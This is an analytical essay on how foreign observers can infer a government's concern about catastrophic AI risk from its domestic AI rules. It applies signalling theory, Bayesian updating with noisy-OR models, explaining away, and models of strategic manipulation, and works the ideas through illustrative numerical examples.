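# Mixed motives in AI regulation: what foreign observers can infer about concern over catastrophic risk

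## What a government tries to learn from another country's AI rules

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) for several reasons at once. They want to control what chatbots say, protect consumers, depend less on foreign technology and help domestic firms, and some also want to prevent a catastrophe. A law seldom comes with a reliable account of which reasons led to it. Companies have to comply whatever the reason, but the reason matters to a foreign government that reads the law for clues about what its rival fears.

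If one government slows its work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and its rival does not, the rival takes the lead. If both slow down, both may be better off, provided the rival sees the danger too. In game theory, a rival with "stag hunt" preferences likes joint cooperation best, and one with "prisoner's dilemma" preferences would rather carry on while the other side holds back. A rival that fears an AI catastrophe has, roughly, stag hunt preferences. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, notes that models of how states reassure each other usually assume that neither side can be sure which preferences the other has.

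The regulating state is the government that makes a rule, and the observer is the foreign government or analyst that tries to learn something from it. The observer hopes to find catastrophic-risk concern, which means a government's sincere belief that advanced AI could cause mass harm, through misuse or loss of control, and its willingness to make sacrifices to prevent this. The definition requires both because a government that believes in the danger but would give up nothing to avert it is no better a partner in restraint than one unaware of the danger.

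Direct evidence that a government is concerned about catastrophic risk from AI is scarce. Cabinets deliberate in secret, and politicians give up almost nothing by making a speech about the dangers of AI. Domestic rules, by contrast, are public, burden companies that would rather avoid them, and take money to enforce. Analysts already treat such rules as signals to other countries. For example, Owen Daniels of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, discussed the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI in the op-ed *Costly signaling* (2023) and stressed the importance of clear signals in AI policy.

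### Signals and unintentional evidence

Governments reveal things both on purpose and by accident. The political scientist Robert Jervis based a theory on a related contrast in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) summarises it as a distinction between signals, by which an actor declares its intentions with little effort, and indices, which are too difficult to fake or too deeply part of what the actor is. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) gives social unrest as an example of an index. An observer who thinks that governments start wars to distract their citizens will watch a rival for riots and strikes, and the rival is unlikely to stage riots to mislead anyone. Biologists draw a similar distinction. A wolf can learn from a deer's limp that the deer will be easy to catch, though the deer does not limp for the wolf's benefit.

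Snyder equates Jervis's distinction with the one scholars now draw between "cheap talk" and "costly signals". The newer terms are useful, but they capture only one reason why evidence is hard to fake, which is its cost. Evidence can also be hard to fake because nobody produced it with a foreign audience in mind, even where the cost is small.

Most domestic AI rules are closer to unintentional signals than deliberate ones, because officials write them for companies, courts and voters. Officials who are not thinking about foreign observers have no reason to deceive them, but observers may also learn less from the rules they write. A government trying to reassure a rival will look for an act that only a worried government would choose. An official drafting a rule for the home market has no such aim, and may well choose something that governments without that worry would also have chosen. The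 lack of a motive to deceive may not last either, since a government that learns foreigners are reading its rules can start to write them with those readers in mind.

### Why cost makes a signal credible

The standard account of credibility comes from economics. The encyclopedia entry *Signaling Games* (2007) describes a basic game in which an informed player chooses a signal, and an uninformed player sees the signal and chooses an action. The informed player's private information is called its "type". In the example that Michael Spence made famous in 1973, a job applicant knows his own ability and uses education as a signal, and the employer sees the diploma but not the ability. Spence assumed that education does not affect productivity, so the diploma is useful to the employer only for what it reveals about the applicant.

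In an invented example, employers pay 100 to workers they believe are able and 60 to the rest, so being taken for an able worker is worth 40. Getting a degree takes effort equivalent to losing 20 for an able worker and 50 for a less able one. The able worker gains 20 by studying and the less able one would lose 10, so only the able worker studies and the employer can trust the diploma. The diploma is credible because the degree takes more effort for the less able worker. If the effort were equivalent to 20 for both, both would get the degree, and if it were 50 for both, neither would. In either case, the employer couldn't tell them apart.

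James Fearon applied the idea to states in 1997 with two mechanisms. A state that sinks costs spends money at the outset and cannot get it back, whatever happens next. A state that ties its hands incurs a cost only if it later backs down, for instance because voters or allies punish it for breaking a public promise. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that the two mechanisms differ in whether the cost falls now or later and whether it depends on what the state goes on to do. These two properties allow four combinations, of which the literature had discussed only two. Quek named the other two installment costs and reducible costs. CSET's report *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applied all four to AI.

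| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it falls on a state that breaks its commitment | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the outset | No | Licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms |
| Installment costs | Later, often over years | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, or accounting for the AI chips in data centres |
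| Reducible costs | At the outset | Yes, the state can earn them back | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect |

Real measures usually combine more than one kind of cost. Quek gives the example of a nuclear base on an ally's soil. Building the base is a sunk cost, and keeping it safe and staffed is an installment cost. A national institute for testing AI models would combine the same two kinds.

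CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs rather badly, since a sunk cost is gone whether or not the sender backs down. For observers of AI rules, it works better to define a costly signal more broadly, as an act that a government would find worth its cost if it held the belief in question but not otherwise. The cost must also fall on the government itself. A licensing rule may be very expensive for AI companies but cheap for the ministry that runs it. Such a rule is costly to the government only to the extent that the government bears the effects of slower growth, angry companies or enforcement expenses.

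In 2017, Quek tested how people read such costs by telling 1,707 American adults that Country X threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each participant saw one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged how likely X was to carry out its threat. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, only the high cost made the threat more credible than no cost at all. Reducible costs made it more credible at both the low and high levels. The participants were members of the public judging a military threat between imaginary countries, so the result applies only loosely to ministries judging AI rules. Still, it suggests that a registration form and a modest fee will persuade few foreigners that a government is concerned about catastrophic risk.

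### When another motive repays the cost

One of CSET's examples of a sunk cost, licensing and registration for algorithms, also shows the weakness of the whole approach. A government might want a register of powerful AI systems because it fears catastrophe, or because it wants to know whom to contact when a chatbot insults the head of state.

Let *c* be the value of what a state gives up by adopting a rule, *b* the value it places on the resulting reduction in catastrophic risk, and *m* the value of everything else the rule brings it. The state adopts the rule if *b* + *m* is greater than *c*. If the state has no concern about catastrophic risk, *b* is zero, so it adopts the rule only if *m* alone is greater than *c*. Adoption therefore distinguishes a concerned state from an unconcerned one only when *c* is larger than *m* and smaller than *b* + *m*.

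Suppose a testing rule costs 10, and a worried government values the added safety at 12. If the rule has no other use, only the worried government adopts it. Now suppose both governments are also censors and value the chance to inspect every chatbot before release at 11. China's testing rules for generative AI allow its officials to make such inspections. Both governments now adopt the rule, so an observer can no longer tell them apart, even though the cost is still 10. According to Yoder, a credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not cost the honest one anything. A testing rule fails that condition, however expensive it is, if its value for censorship exceeds its cost.

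This repayment resembles Quek's reducible costs but works differently. In Quek's experiment, Country X recovers what it spent only if it carries out its threat, so a bluffer never gets the money back. A censoring government recovers the cost of testing even if it has never considered catastrophic risk.

A confound is a second cause that could have produced the same evidence, which makes it weaker evidence of the first cause. How much weaker depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a state is to adopt a rule if it is concerned about catastrophe than if it is not. If the ratio is one, the rule provides no information about whether the state is concerned.

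Yoder calls the same problem in security policy "issue ambiguity." China's push for control of the South China Sea could serve at least four aims: natural resources, regional military power, command of maritime trade, and national identity. The United States cares a great deal about some of these and little about others, so what it should infer depends on which aim China is pursuing. Yoder compares this to solving an equation for one unknown without knowing the value of another. He also argues that states that want to look harmless have good reason to maintain the ambiguity, by attributing an unfriendly act to an issue the other side cares little about. Domestic AI rules can be ambiguous even when officials are candid, because one ministry may support a text for its censorship provisions while another supports it for its safety tests.

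### The five motives

A government concerned about catastrophic risk might require a test of whether a frontier model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Four other motives can produce rules that look similar from abroad.

- *Content control* means regulating what AI systems may say, for political or ideological reasons. A government might order chatbots to refuse questions about a banned party.
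- *Consumer protection* means regulating AI products to protect users from deception, dependence, discrimination or injury. A rule might oblige companion apps to remind users that they are talking to a machine.
- *Digital sovereignty* is the aim of reducing a state's dependence on foreign technology and keeping legal authority over it. A law might confine public bodies to AI services that run on servers inside the country.
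- *Industrial protection* means giving domestic firms an advantage over foreign ones, openly or under another justification. A certification office might approve local models in a week and foreign ones in a year.

Digital sovereignty and industrial protection often go together, but a policy can serve one without the other. If a state builds its own model for use in its ministries, it becomes less dependent on foreigners without helping any private firm. Taxing foreign chatbots to favour a local company that runs on foreign chips helps the company but leaves the state as dependent as before.

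Language can make motives harder to tell apart. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", including the political security of the state. A rule requiring an *anquan* assessment could therefore be motivated by censorship, fear of catastrophe, or both.

When content control is enough to explain a rule, the rule is not evidence for or against concern about catastrophic risk. In the algebra above, a large *m* implies nothing about *b*. The absence of a rule doesn't show a lack of concern either, because even a worried government will not adopt one if *c* is greater than *b* and *m* together.

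Observers can learn more about a government's motives from single clauses than from whole laws. A diagnostic provision is a clause that a government would probably write if it were concerned about catastrophic risk, but not if it had only the other motives. The pathogen test is a fair candidate because it does little for a censor or for a firm that wants protection from foreign competitors. A general duty to test models before release is a poor candidate because any of the listed motives could explain it.

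### Belief, capacity and future conduct

A government that asks whether a rival takes AI risk seriously is asking three questions, which can have different answers. The first is what the rival believes. The second is what it can enforce, which depends on inspectors, laboratories, access to companies and the legal power to stop them. The third, which matters most to a government weighing its own restraint, is what the rival will do when restraint requires major sacrifices.

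Belief is the hardest to establish, even long afterwards. Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how American and British officials judged the intentions of the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany. She still declined to say whether the officials had judged correctly, because she would have had to establish what Soviet and German leaders believed their own intentions to be. She also distinguishes a state's intentions, meaning its plans, from the motives behind them. The same distinction applies to AI. Two governments may plan the same restriction on frontier models, one because it fears a catastrophe and the other because it wants to hold back a foreign competitor.

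A government's capacity to regulate AI is easier to see from outside than its beliefs about catastrophic risk, and it can have the capacity without believing the risk is real. A government that has spent years testing chatbots for forbidden opinions has staff, procedures and power over its companies. If it came to worry about dangerous capabilities, it could use some of these resources to address them, although the technical skills are different. Conversely, a government may sincerely fear catastrophe and pass a strict law while employing nobody who could tell whether a company had complied.

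Future conduct does not follow from the other two, and Yoder gives two reasons for caution. First, a weaker state that is gaining power often cooperates because it is not yet strong enough to oppose others, so its good behaviour today is a poor guide to what it will do later. He cites American observers of China in the early 2000s, who saw little sign that China was trying to overturn the existing order but knew that even a hostile China would have had reason to behave that way. By the same reasoning, a country that trails in AI gives up little by endorsing limits on frontier models, and would give up much more if it held the lead. Second, restraint can leave even a well-meaning state vulnerable to third parties, so a government may genuinely fear advanced AI and build it anyway.

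Governments also change, and installment costs are credible only while somebody keeps incurring them. Quek notes that a state that can stop may need some further commitment to make its promise believable. The American executive order of 2023 had no such protection, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A foreign observer could have judged the Biden administration's beliefs correctly and still been wrong about what the United States would do fifteen months after the order.

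## How much a rule shows when another motive could have produced it

An observer who sees a rival adopt an AI rule has to decide how far to revise an earlier estimate of the rival's catastrophic-risk concern. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the revision. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

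odds of concern after seeing the rule = odds before × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this section are illustrative and are not estimates for any real government. The observer starts with a probability of 0.30 that the regulating state is concerned about catastrophic risk, so the odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The state then orders AI companies to test their models before release. Concern could have led to that order, but so could one other motive, such as content control.

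### Two motives that can each produce the rule

To find the likelihood ratio, the observer needs a model of how motives combine. A common choice is the "noisy-OR" model, which *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013) describes with examples. In this model, each cause that is present has its own chance of producing the effect, regardless of whether the other causes are present or succeed. The "leak" is the probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present.

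Suppose that concern would lead to the testing rule with probability 0.6, and the other motive with probability 0.7. A further probability of 0.05, called the leak, covers reasons the observer has not thought of, such as a minister copying a neighbour's law. The rule is absent only if none of the three produces it, so to find the probability of the rule when both motives are present, the observer multiplies the three chances of failure and subtracts the result from one.

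| Motives present | Calculation | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 − 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Concern only | 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 | 0.62 |
| Other motive only | 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 | 0.715 |
| Both | 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.886 |

*NOISY-OR*, a page of University of Washington course notes, gives a simpler formula for a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. If each cause alone would trigger the alarm with probability *p*₁ or *p*₂, the two together trigger it with probability *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂. For 0.6 and 0.7 this gives 0.88, and the leak accounts for the remaining 0.006 in the table.

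If the observer knows that the state has no interest in censoring chatbots, a concerned state adopts the rule with probability 0.62 and an unconcerned state with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 12.4, which raises the odds of concern from 0.43 to 5.3 and the probability from 0.30 to 0.84. If the observer knows that the state does want to censor chatbots, the probabilities of adoption are 0.886 and 0.715. The ratio is 1.24, and the probability of concern rises only to 0.35. The wish to censor makes a concerned state more likely to adopt the rule, but it also makes an unconcerned state almost as likely to adopt it.

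More often, the observer is unsure whether the other motive is present. If its probability is 0.50, a concerned state adopts the rule with probability 0.753 (the average of 0.62 and 0.886) and an unconcerned one with probability 0.3825. The ratio is 1.97, which raises the observer's belief in concern to 0.46. This is well below the midpoint between 0.84 and 0.35 because the rule also raises the probability of the other motive, from 0.50 to 0.78, and the rule is only weak evidence of concern when that motive is present.

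In the extreme case, the other motive is always enough to produce the rule. A censoring state adopts the rule whether or not it fears catastrophe, so the ratio is one and belief stays at 0.30. This holds even when the rule is rare. Rasmusen (2005), in *Signalling*, gives an example in which one worker in a thousand receives free education regardless of ability, and nobody else finds education worth paying for. An employer who meets one of these graduates should still think there is an even chance that the worker has low ability. Similarly, a rule that only a few countries have adopted can be no evidence of concern if those countries would have adopted it anyway.

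### Explaining away

An observer who is unsure about the other motive and then learns that the state censors chatbots should lower the probability of concern from 0.46 to 0.35. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), called this pattern "explaining away". Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, illustrate it with a homeowner who finds the lawn wet and concludes that the new sprinklers worked overnight. The morning paper then reports rain. The rain accounts for the wet grass, so the homeowner has less reason to think the sprinklers came on, even though the rain did nothing to stop them.

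The psychologists Khemlani and Oppenheimer call this drop "explaining away" when belief falls back to its original level, and "discounting" when it falls below that level. In the noisy-OR example, belief in concern can return to 0.30 but cannot fall below it, because concern never makes the rule less likely. An observer therefore goes too far in concluding that a government willing to censor its chatbots must be indifferent to catastrophe, unless separate evidence shows that the two motives seldom occur together.

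How far belief falls depends on what the observer has learned about the other motive. Knowing only that it was present lowers belief to 0.35. If a leaked memo proves that the censors would have pushed the rule through by themselves, the state would have had the rule with or without concern, so belief returns to 0.30. People seem to find the weaker kind of information harder to use. In one experiment reported in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (Fischhoff and Shaklee, 1977), the presence of a second possible cause did not change how likely participants thought it was that the first had influenced an event. They lowered their estimates only when they learned that the second cause had definitely influenced it. A foreign ministry with the same habit would stay at 0.84 until it found the memo, even though knowing that a censorship motive was present should already have lowered its belief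 to 0.35.

Evidence for one motive counts against another only once the observer has seen the rule. In an example from Pearl (1987), Harry seems injured, so someone expects him to be unable to stand. Drunkenness would also leave him unable to stand, but the expectation is no reason to suspect that he is drunk. Similarly, an observer who knows that a state censors its press may expect it to regulate chatbots, but neither the censorship nor the expectation is evidence about whether the state is concerned about catastrophe.

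The calculation is simpler if no rule appears. Agosta (2013) points out that in a noisy-OR model the two causes remain independent given one of the two possible outcomes, which here is the absence of a rule. A concerned state is 0.4 times as likely as an unconcerned one to have no testing rule, whether the other motive is absent (0.38 against 0.95) or present (0.114 against 0.285). Either way, the observer's probability that the state is concerned falls from 0.30 to 0.15. In this model, an observer could therefore learn something about a state's concern from a missing rule without knowing anything about its other motives.

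### When motives need each other

Explaining away does not follow merely from there being two causes. Henrion and Druzdzel worked out the exact condition for causes that are independent to begin with. Learning of the other motive lowers belief in concern if

P(rule | both) × P(rule | neither) < P(rule | concern only) × P(rule | other only)

In the example, the left side is 0.886 × 0.05, or about 0.04, and the right side is 0.62 × 0.715, or about 0.44. Rearranged, the condition is that the likelihood ratio for concern must be smaller when the other motive is present than when it is absent. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (2013) adds that every noisy-OR model behaves this way, with or without a leak.

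Governments do not always fit the noisy-OR model. Suppose the testing rule costs a state 10, and the added safety and the added control over chatbots are worth 6 each. Only the two benefits together cover the cost. Allowing for chance, the probability that the state adopts the rule might be 0.05 with neither motive, 0.10 with either one alone and 0.80 with both.

Now the inference is reversed. Learning that the state wants to censor chatbots gives a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the observer's belief in concern from 0.30 to 0.77, while learning that it doesn't gives a ratio of 2 and raises belief only to 0.46. Henrion and Druzdzel give the example of smoke from a fire that needed both flammable material and a source of ignition. Someone who sees the smoke and then finds the flammable material has more reason to suspect a source of ignition. The equivalent in AI policy would be a safety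 ministry too weak to pass a law without the censors' votes. An observer should therefore find out whether one group of officials could have passed the rule alone before treating the other group's support as a reason to doubt the state's concern.

### Finding a diagnostic provision, or failing to find one

An observer who knows about the censorship motive assigns a probability of 0.35 to the state being concerned about catastrophic risk, but the text of the rule may contain more evidence. Suppose a concerned state that passes the law includes a diagnostic provision, such as the pathogen test, with probability 0.5, and an unconcerned state that passes it does so with probability 0.05, whatever their other motives.

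If the clause is there, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.05, or 10, and belief rises from 0.35 to 0.84. The rule alone would have justified the same level of belief if the other motive had been absent. The exact match is a coincidence (1.24 × 10 = 12.4), but a single clause can make up for a badly confounded law.

If the clause is missing, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, and belief in concern falls from 0.35 to 0.22. This is lower than the 0.30 the observer started with, because the law is weak evidence for concern and the missing clause is stronger evidence against it. Together they have a likelihood ratio of 0.65. If the observer had known that the other motive was absent, the missing clause would have reduced belief only from 0.84 to 0.74. At even odds on the other motive, the law and the missing clause almost cancel out, and belief ends at 0.31.

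A missing clause is informative only if a concerned state would have been fairly likely to include it. Suppose a concerned state includes the clause with probability 0.1 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio for finding the clause is still 10, so its presence is as persuasive as before. But the ratio for its absence is 0.91, which lowers the probability that the state is concerned only from 0.35 to 0.33, because few states of either kind include such a clause.

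Secrecy also weakens the evidence. A concerned state might put half of its pathogen tests into unpublished instructions to laboratories, which would lower the probability of finding one in the public text from 0.5 to 0.25. If the clause is missing, the observer's belief that the state is concerned then falls from 0.35 back to 0.30, rather than to 0.22. The observer should ask where else the state could have put the clause before drawing a conclusion from its absence.

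### How much of a strict rule to attribute to concern

So far we have treated the rule as either present or absent, but laws also vary in strictness. A state might require one test or twenty, and the fines might be trivial or ruinous. When a law is stricter than expected, the observer has to decide how much of the extra strictness to attribute to concern over catastrophic risk.

Economists have a formula for this kind of problem, which *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) uses to explain why people sometimes do fewer good deeds when paid. Payment makes it harder for others to tell whether a person acted out of generosity or for the money. The paper cites an experiment with 238 people in which 52 per cent of the women agreed to join a blood-donor programme without payment, but only 30 per cent did when offered about $7. When the women could give the fee to a cancer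 charity, 53 per cent agreed.

Let *s* be the difference between a law's actual stringency and what the observer expected. Let *x* be the part of the difference that comes from concern and *z* the part that comes from the other motive, so that *s* = *x* + *z*. The observer sees only *s*, and estimates *x* as some fixed share *k* of it. The best share is the one that makes the average squared error as small as possible, and that average is

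Var(*x*) − 2*k* Cov(*x*, *s*) + *k*² Var(*s*)

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. Cov stands for covariance, which is the correlation between two quantities multiplied by both their standard deviations. Setting the derivative with respect to *k* equal to zero gives *k* = Cov(*x*, *s*)/Var(*s*). Because *s* is the sum of *x* and *z*, Cov(*x*, *s*) equals Var(*x*) + Cov(*x*, *z*), and Var(*s*) equals Var(*x*) + Var(*z*) + 2Cov(*x*, *z*). Writing σ for a standard deviation and *r* for the correlation between the two motives, the share is

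*k* = (σₓ² + *r*σₓσ_z) / (σₓ² + σ_z² + 2*r*σₓσ_z)

Bénabou and Tirole assume that both motives follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). In that case, *k* gives the observer's exact average belief about *x* after seeing *s*, as well as the best estimate of this simple form.

Suppose that the part of stringency due to concern has a standard deviation of 1 across governments, and the part due to the other motive has a standard deviation of 2. If the two are uncorrelated, concern's share of the variance in stringency is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. The other motive's share is four times as large because the formula squares the standard deviations. A law that is five points stricter than expected should therefore raise the observer's estimate of the concern component by one point. The observer remains almost as uncertain about that component as before, since its standard deviation falls only from 1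 to 0.89.

At a correlation of 0.5, the share is (1 + 1)/(1 + 4 + 2), or 0.29. A positive correlation might arise if governments that distrust technology companies tend to regulate them for every reason. Bénabou and Tirole remark that a positive correlation tends to reduce the share, but this holds only when the other motive varies less than the one of interest. Here the other motive varies more, so the correlation raises the share. If the two motives were perfectly correlated, concern would account for one point of stringency in every three, compared with one in five when they are unrelated.

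At a correlation of −0.5, the share is (1 − 1)/(1 + 4 − 2), which is zero. A negative correlation might arise if the governments most eager to protect domestic firms were also the most dismissive of catastrophic risk. At this correlation, a government whose concern adds one extra point of stringency has, on average, one point less from the other motive. These effects cancel, so strict laws are no more common among concerned governments than among others. If the correlation were −0.75, the share would be −0.25, and an unexpectedly strict law would be evidence of less concern.

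The weight a state gives to the other motive also matters. In the original model, this weight is the size of the payment, which multiplies the person's desire for money. If the weight on censorship doubled, the standard deviation of that motive's contribution would rise from 2 to 4, and the share for uncorrelated motives would drop from 0.20 to 0.06. The same law would therefore be much weaker evidence of concern in a year when the government was preoccupied with dissent.

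### Using several provisions to separate several motives

One measurement cannot in general reveal two unknowns. Rasmusen describes an entrepreneur selling shares in a company to investors who know neither its average value nor its risk. If the entrepreneur keeps only a tenth of the shares, the company may be low-value and safe, or high-value and risky. The investors can tell which once they also see the offer price, because the entrepreneur would set a different price for each kind of company. An observer of AI rules can likewise try looking at several provisions together.

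Suppose that each motive adds to the strictness of two provisions at fixed rates.

| Provision | Points for each unit of concern | Points for each unit of the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of AI models | 1 | 2 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 3 | 1 |

The observer scores the registration duty at 8 and the testing duty at 9. If *x* is the amount of concern and *z* the amount of the other motive, then *x* + 2*z* = 8 and 3*x* + *z* = 9. The only solution is *x* = 2 and *z* = 3, so the observer has separated the motives even though each contributed to both provisions.

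This would have failed if each unit of the other motive had added 2 points to registration and 6 to testing. The testing score would always be three times the registration score, so the second score would give observers no new information. Scores of 8 and 24 would fit a state with 8 units of concern and no other motive, a state with 4 units of the other motive and no concern, or any mixture on the line between them.

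Each motive has a pattern, which is the list of its effects across all the provisions. An observer can separate the motives if these patterns are linearly independent, meaning that no motive's pattern can be built by adding up multiples of the others' patterns. With two motives, this means that neither pattern is a multiple of the other. With five motives, the observer needs at least five provisions, but even fifty are not enough if one motive's pattern is a multiple of another's. In the special case of a perfectly diagnostic provision, only concern has any effect, so the observer can infer the level of concern from that provision alone.

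Patterns that differ only slightly satisfy the condition but are of little use in practice. Suppose each unit of either motive adds 1 point to a state's score for registration. For testing, each unit of concern adds 1 point and each unit of the other motive adds 1.1. A state with 2 units of concern and 3 of the other motive would score 5 on registration and 5.3 on testing. If the observer misjudges the testing score as 5.4, they will infer 1 unit of concern and 4 of the other motive. An error of a tenth of a point halves the estimate of concern, and nobody can score the strictness of a law that precisely.

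### Where the models fail

The observer does not know the probabilities, and some of the results are sensitive to them. When the other motive was absent, the testing rule raised belief to 0.84, but that figure assumed a leak of 0.05. With a leak of 0.01 belief would rise to 0.96, and with a leak of 0.20 only to 0.59. When the other motive is present, belief stays between 0.34 and 0.35 over the same range of leaks. Raising the strength of the other motive from 0.4 to 0.95 lowers belief only from 0.43 to 0.31. An observer can therefore be fairly confident that a rule is weak evidence when the other motive is present, but should be much less confident about how strong the evidence is when that motive is absent.

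Diagnostic provisions have the same weakness, since their value depends on a small probability that is hard to estimate. The observer may think that an unconcerned state would write the pathogen test with probability 0.05, but suspect that the true figure is 0.25, perhaps because a biotechnology lobby also wants the test. If both figures seem equally likely, the observer should use their average, 0.15. Finding the clause then raises the observer's belief that the state is concerned from 0.35 to 0.64, rather than to the 0.84 that a probability of 0.05 would give.

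The list of motives may also be wrong. Khemlani and Oppenheimer report four things that determine how much a second cause should weaken belief in the first: how common the causes are, how reliably each one produces the effect, whether they tend to occur together, and how many there are. The example used one alternative motive. If two were present, each with a strength of 0.7, the testing rule would raise belief in concern only from 0.30 to 0.31. The noisy-OR calculation also assumed that states with the other motive are as likely to be concerned as states without it. If that is false, learning about the other motive changes the observer's belief in concern before the observer sees a rule.

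Provisions may depend on one another. Suppose a law contains two diagnostic clauses, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. If the state chose them separately, the observer can multiply the ratios, and belief rises from 0.35 to 0.98. If the drafters copied both from the same foreign template, the second clause adds nothing and belief should stop at 0.84. Even clauses chosen separately will tend to appear together across countries, because the same motive can lead a state to adopt both. As Pearl notes, two effects of a common cause support each other, so finding one clause should raise the observer's expectation of finding the other, in this example from 0.21 to 0.43. Multiplying the ratios is wrong only when something besides the state's motives connects the clauses, such as a template, a shared committee, a deal between ministries or a decision to plant clauses for foreign readers.

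Observers can draw different conclusions from the same rule because they start from different priors. Suppose one analyst puts the probability of concern at 0.05 and another at 0.70. If a state they both know to be a censor adopts the testing rule, their estimates rise to 0.06 and 0.74. If the law also contains the pathogen test, the estimates rise to 0.39 and 0.97, so the first analyst still thinks concern is less likely than not. Two analysts who share a prior of 0.30 for concern can also disagree if they hold different views about the other motive. If one puts the probability that the state wants to censor chatbots at 0.1 and the other at 0.9, the testing rule alone raises the first analyst's estimate of concern to 0.70 and the second's to 0.36.

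## Strategic labelling by governments and biased reading by observers

The calculations so far assume that officials write AI rules without thinking of foreign readers, and that those readers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. But a government that knows its rivals study its rules can write them to make an impression, and a rival may interpret them to fit what it already thinks of that government.

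### How being watched changes an act

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik 2019) models people who differ in two ways. Their natural action is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it. Their gaming ability is how easily they can inflate that action to make a better impression. Spence's workers differed only in ability, so a diploma could identify the able ones. When people differ in both ways and the observer sees only one action, an impressive action may come from someone who would have done it anyway or from someone who could easily inflate it.

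Higher stakes lead people to inflate more, and those who can do so cheaply add the most. Frankel and Kartik find that actions then reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. A simplified version shows why:

observed action = natural action + *s* × gaming ability

If natural action and gaming ability are uncorrelated and vary equally from person to person, natural action accounts for 1/(1 + *s*²) of the variance in what the observer sees, where *s* is the strength of the incentive to impress.

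| Strength of incentive (*s*) | Share due to natural action | Share due to gaming ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Additional observers can make a signal less informative, just as higher stakes can. Suppose banks use credit scores to decide who will repay a loan, and landlords then start using them too. Borrowers now have more reason to manage their scores. If the banks alone produced an incentive of 1 and the landlords add another 1, the share due to natural action falls from 0.50 to 0.20. The banks now learn less from the scores, even though they use them as before.

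In a follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) consider an observer whose own response creates the incentive. The observer raises its estimate of the natural action by β points for each extra point it observes. The larger β is, the more people gain by inflating, so in the simplest case β takes the place of *s*. An observer who has only seen people acting naturally starts with β = 1. People react by inflating, the data get worse, and the observer cuts β. People then inflate less, and the observer can raise β a little. The adjustments stop when β = 1/(1 + β²), at about β = 0.68.

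The observer can do better still by committing to a weaker response. If both traits have a variance of 1, the average squared error of the estimate is (1 − β)² + β⁴. This error is 0.32 at β = 0.68 and reaches its minimum of 0.29 at β = 0.59. Taking actions at face value, with β = 1, gives an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring them. The observer has to commit because people inflate their actions less when the response is weaker, and it will then be tempted to give those actions more weight to improve its estimate.

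### Governments that write for foreign readers

Frankel and Kartik discuss credit scoring, school testing and web searching, so applying their model to states is an inference. A state's natural action would be the rule it would write if no foreign government were going to read it. In their slides on the model, *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik relate gaming ability to skill at manipulation, private gain from a better outcome and willingness to cheat. All three have counterparts among states. Some ministries employ people who know what foreign analysts look for. A country that hopes for relief from export controls on AI chips gains more from looking responsible than one that can already buy them. Some governments are more willing than others to enact a clause they will never enforce.

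If the model applies, domestic AI rules are most informative while few foreigners read them. Once foreign governments begin to offer concessions in return for evidence of concern, *s* rises and the rules become weaker evidence. This may also harm the state's own companies, because if a ministry adds clauses for foreign readers, companies can no longer tell from the text which duties the ministry means to enforce.

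In Frankel and Kartik's model, the observer wants to know the natural action, but a foreign government wants to know one of the motives behind it. The rule a state would have written unobserved already mixes concern about catastrophic risk with every other motive. In the earlier example, concern had a standard deviation of 1 and the other motive a standard deviation of 2, so an observer could attribute 0.20 of any unexpected strictness to concern. If gaming adds a third component with a standard deviation of 1, the share drops to 1/(1 + 4 + 1), or 0.17. If the incentive to game doubles, it drops to 0.11. Even if the observer could remove all the gaming, the share would only return to 0.20.

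Committing to a weak response is also harder for a government than for a bank. A foreign ministry could publish a method for scoring other countries' AI rules and promise to give the scores only modest weight. But a new minister could drop the promise, and anyone could use the published method to write a high-scoring law.

### Labels that mislead in both directions

A government can change a rule's title and stated purpose more easily than any other part of it. Suppose a government concerned about catastrophic risk uses the word "safety" in the title of a testing law with probability 0.6, and an unconcerned one does so with probability 0.5. An observer who starts with a 0.30 probability that the government is concerned should raise it to 0.34 if the word appears and lower it to 0.26 if it doesn't. An observer who moves much further than that is treating the label as evidence as strong as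 a policy.

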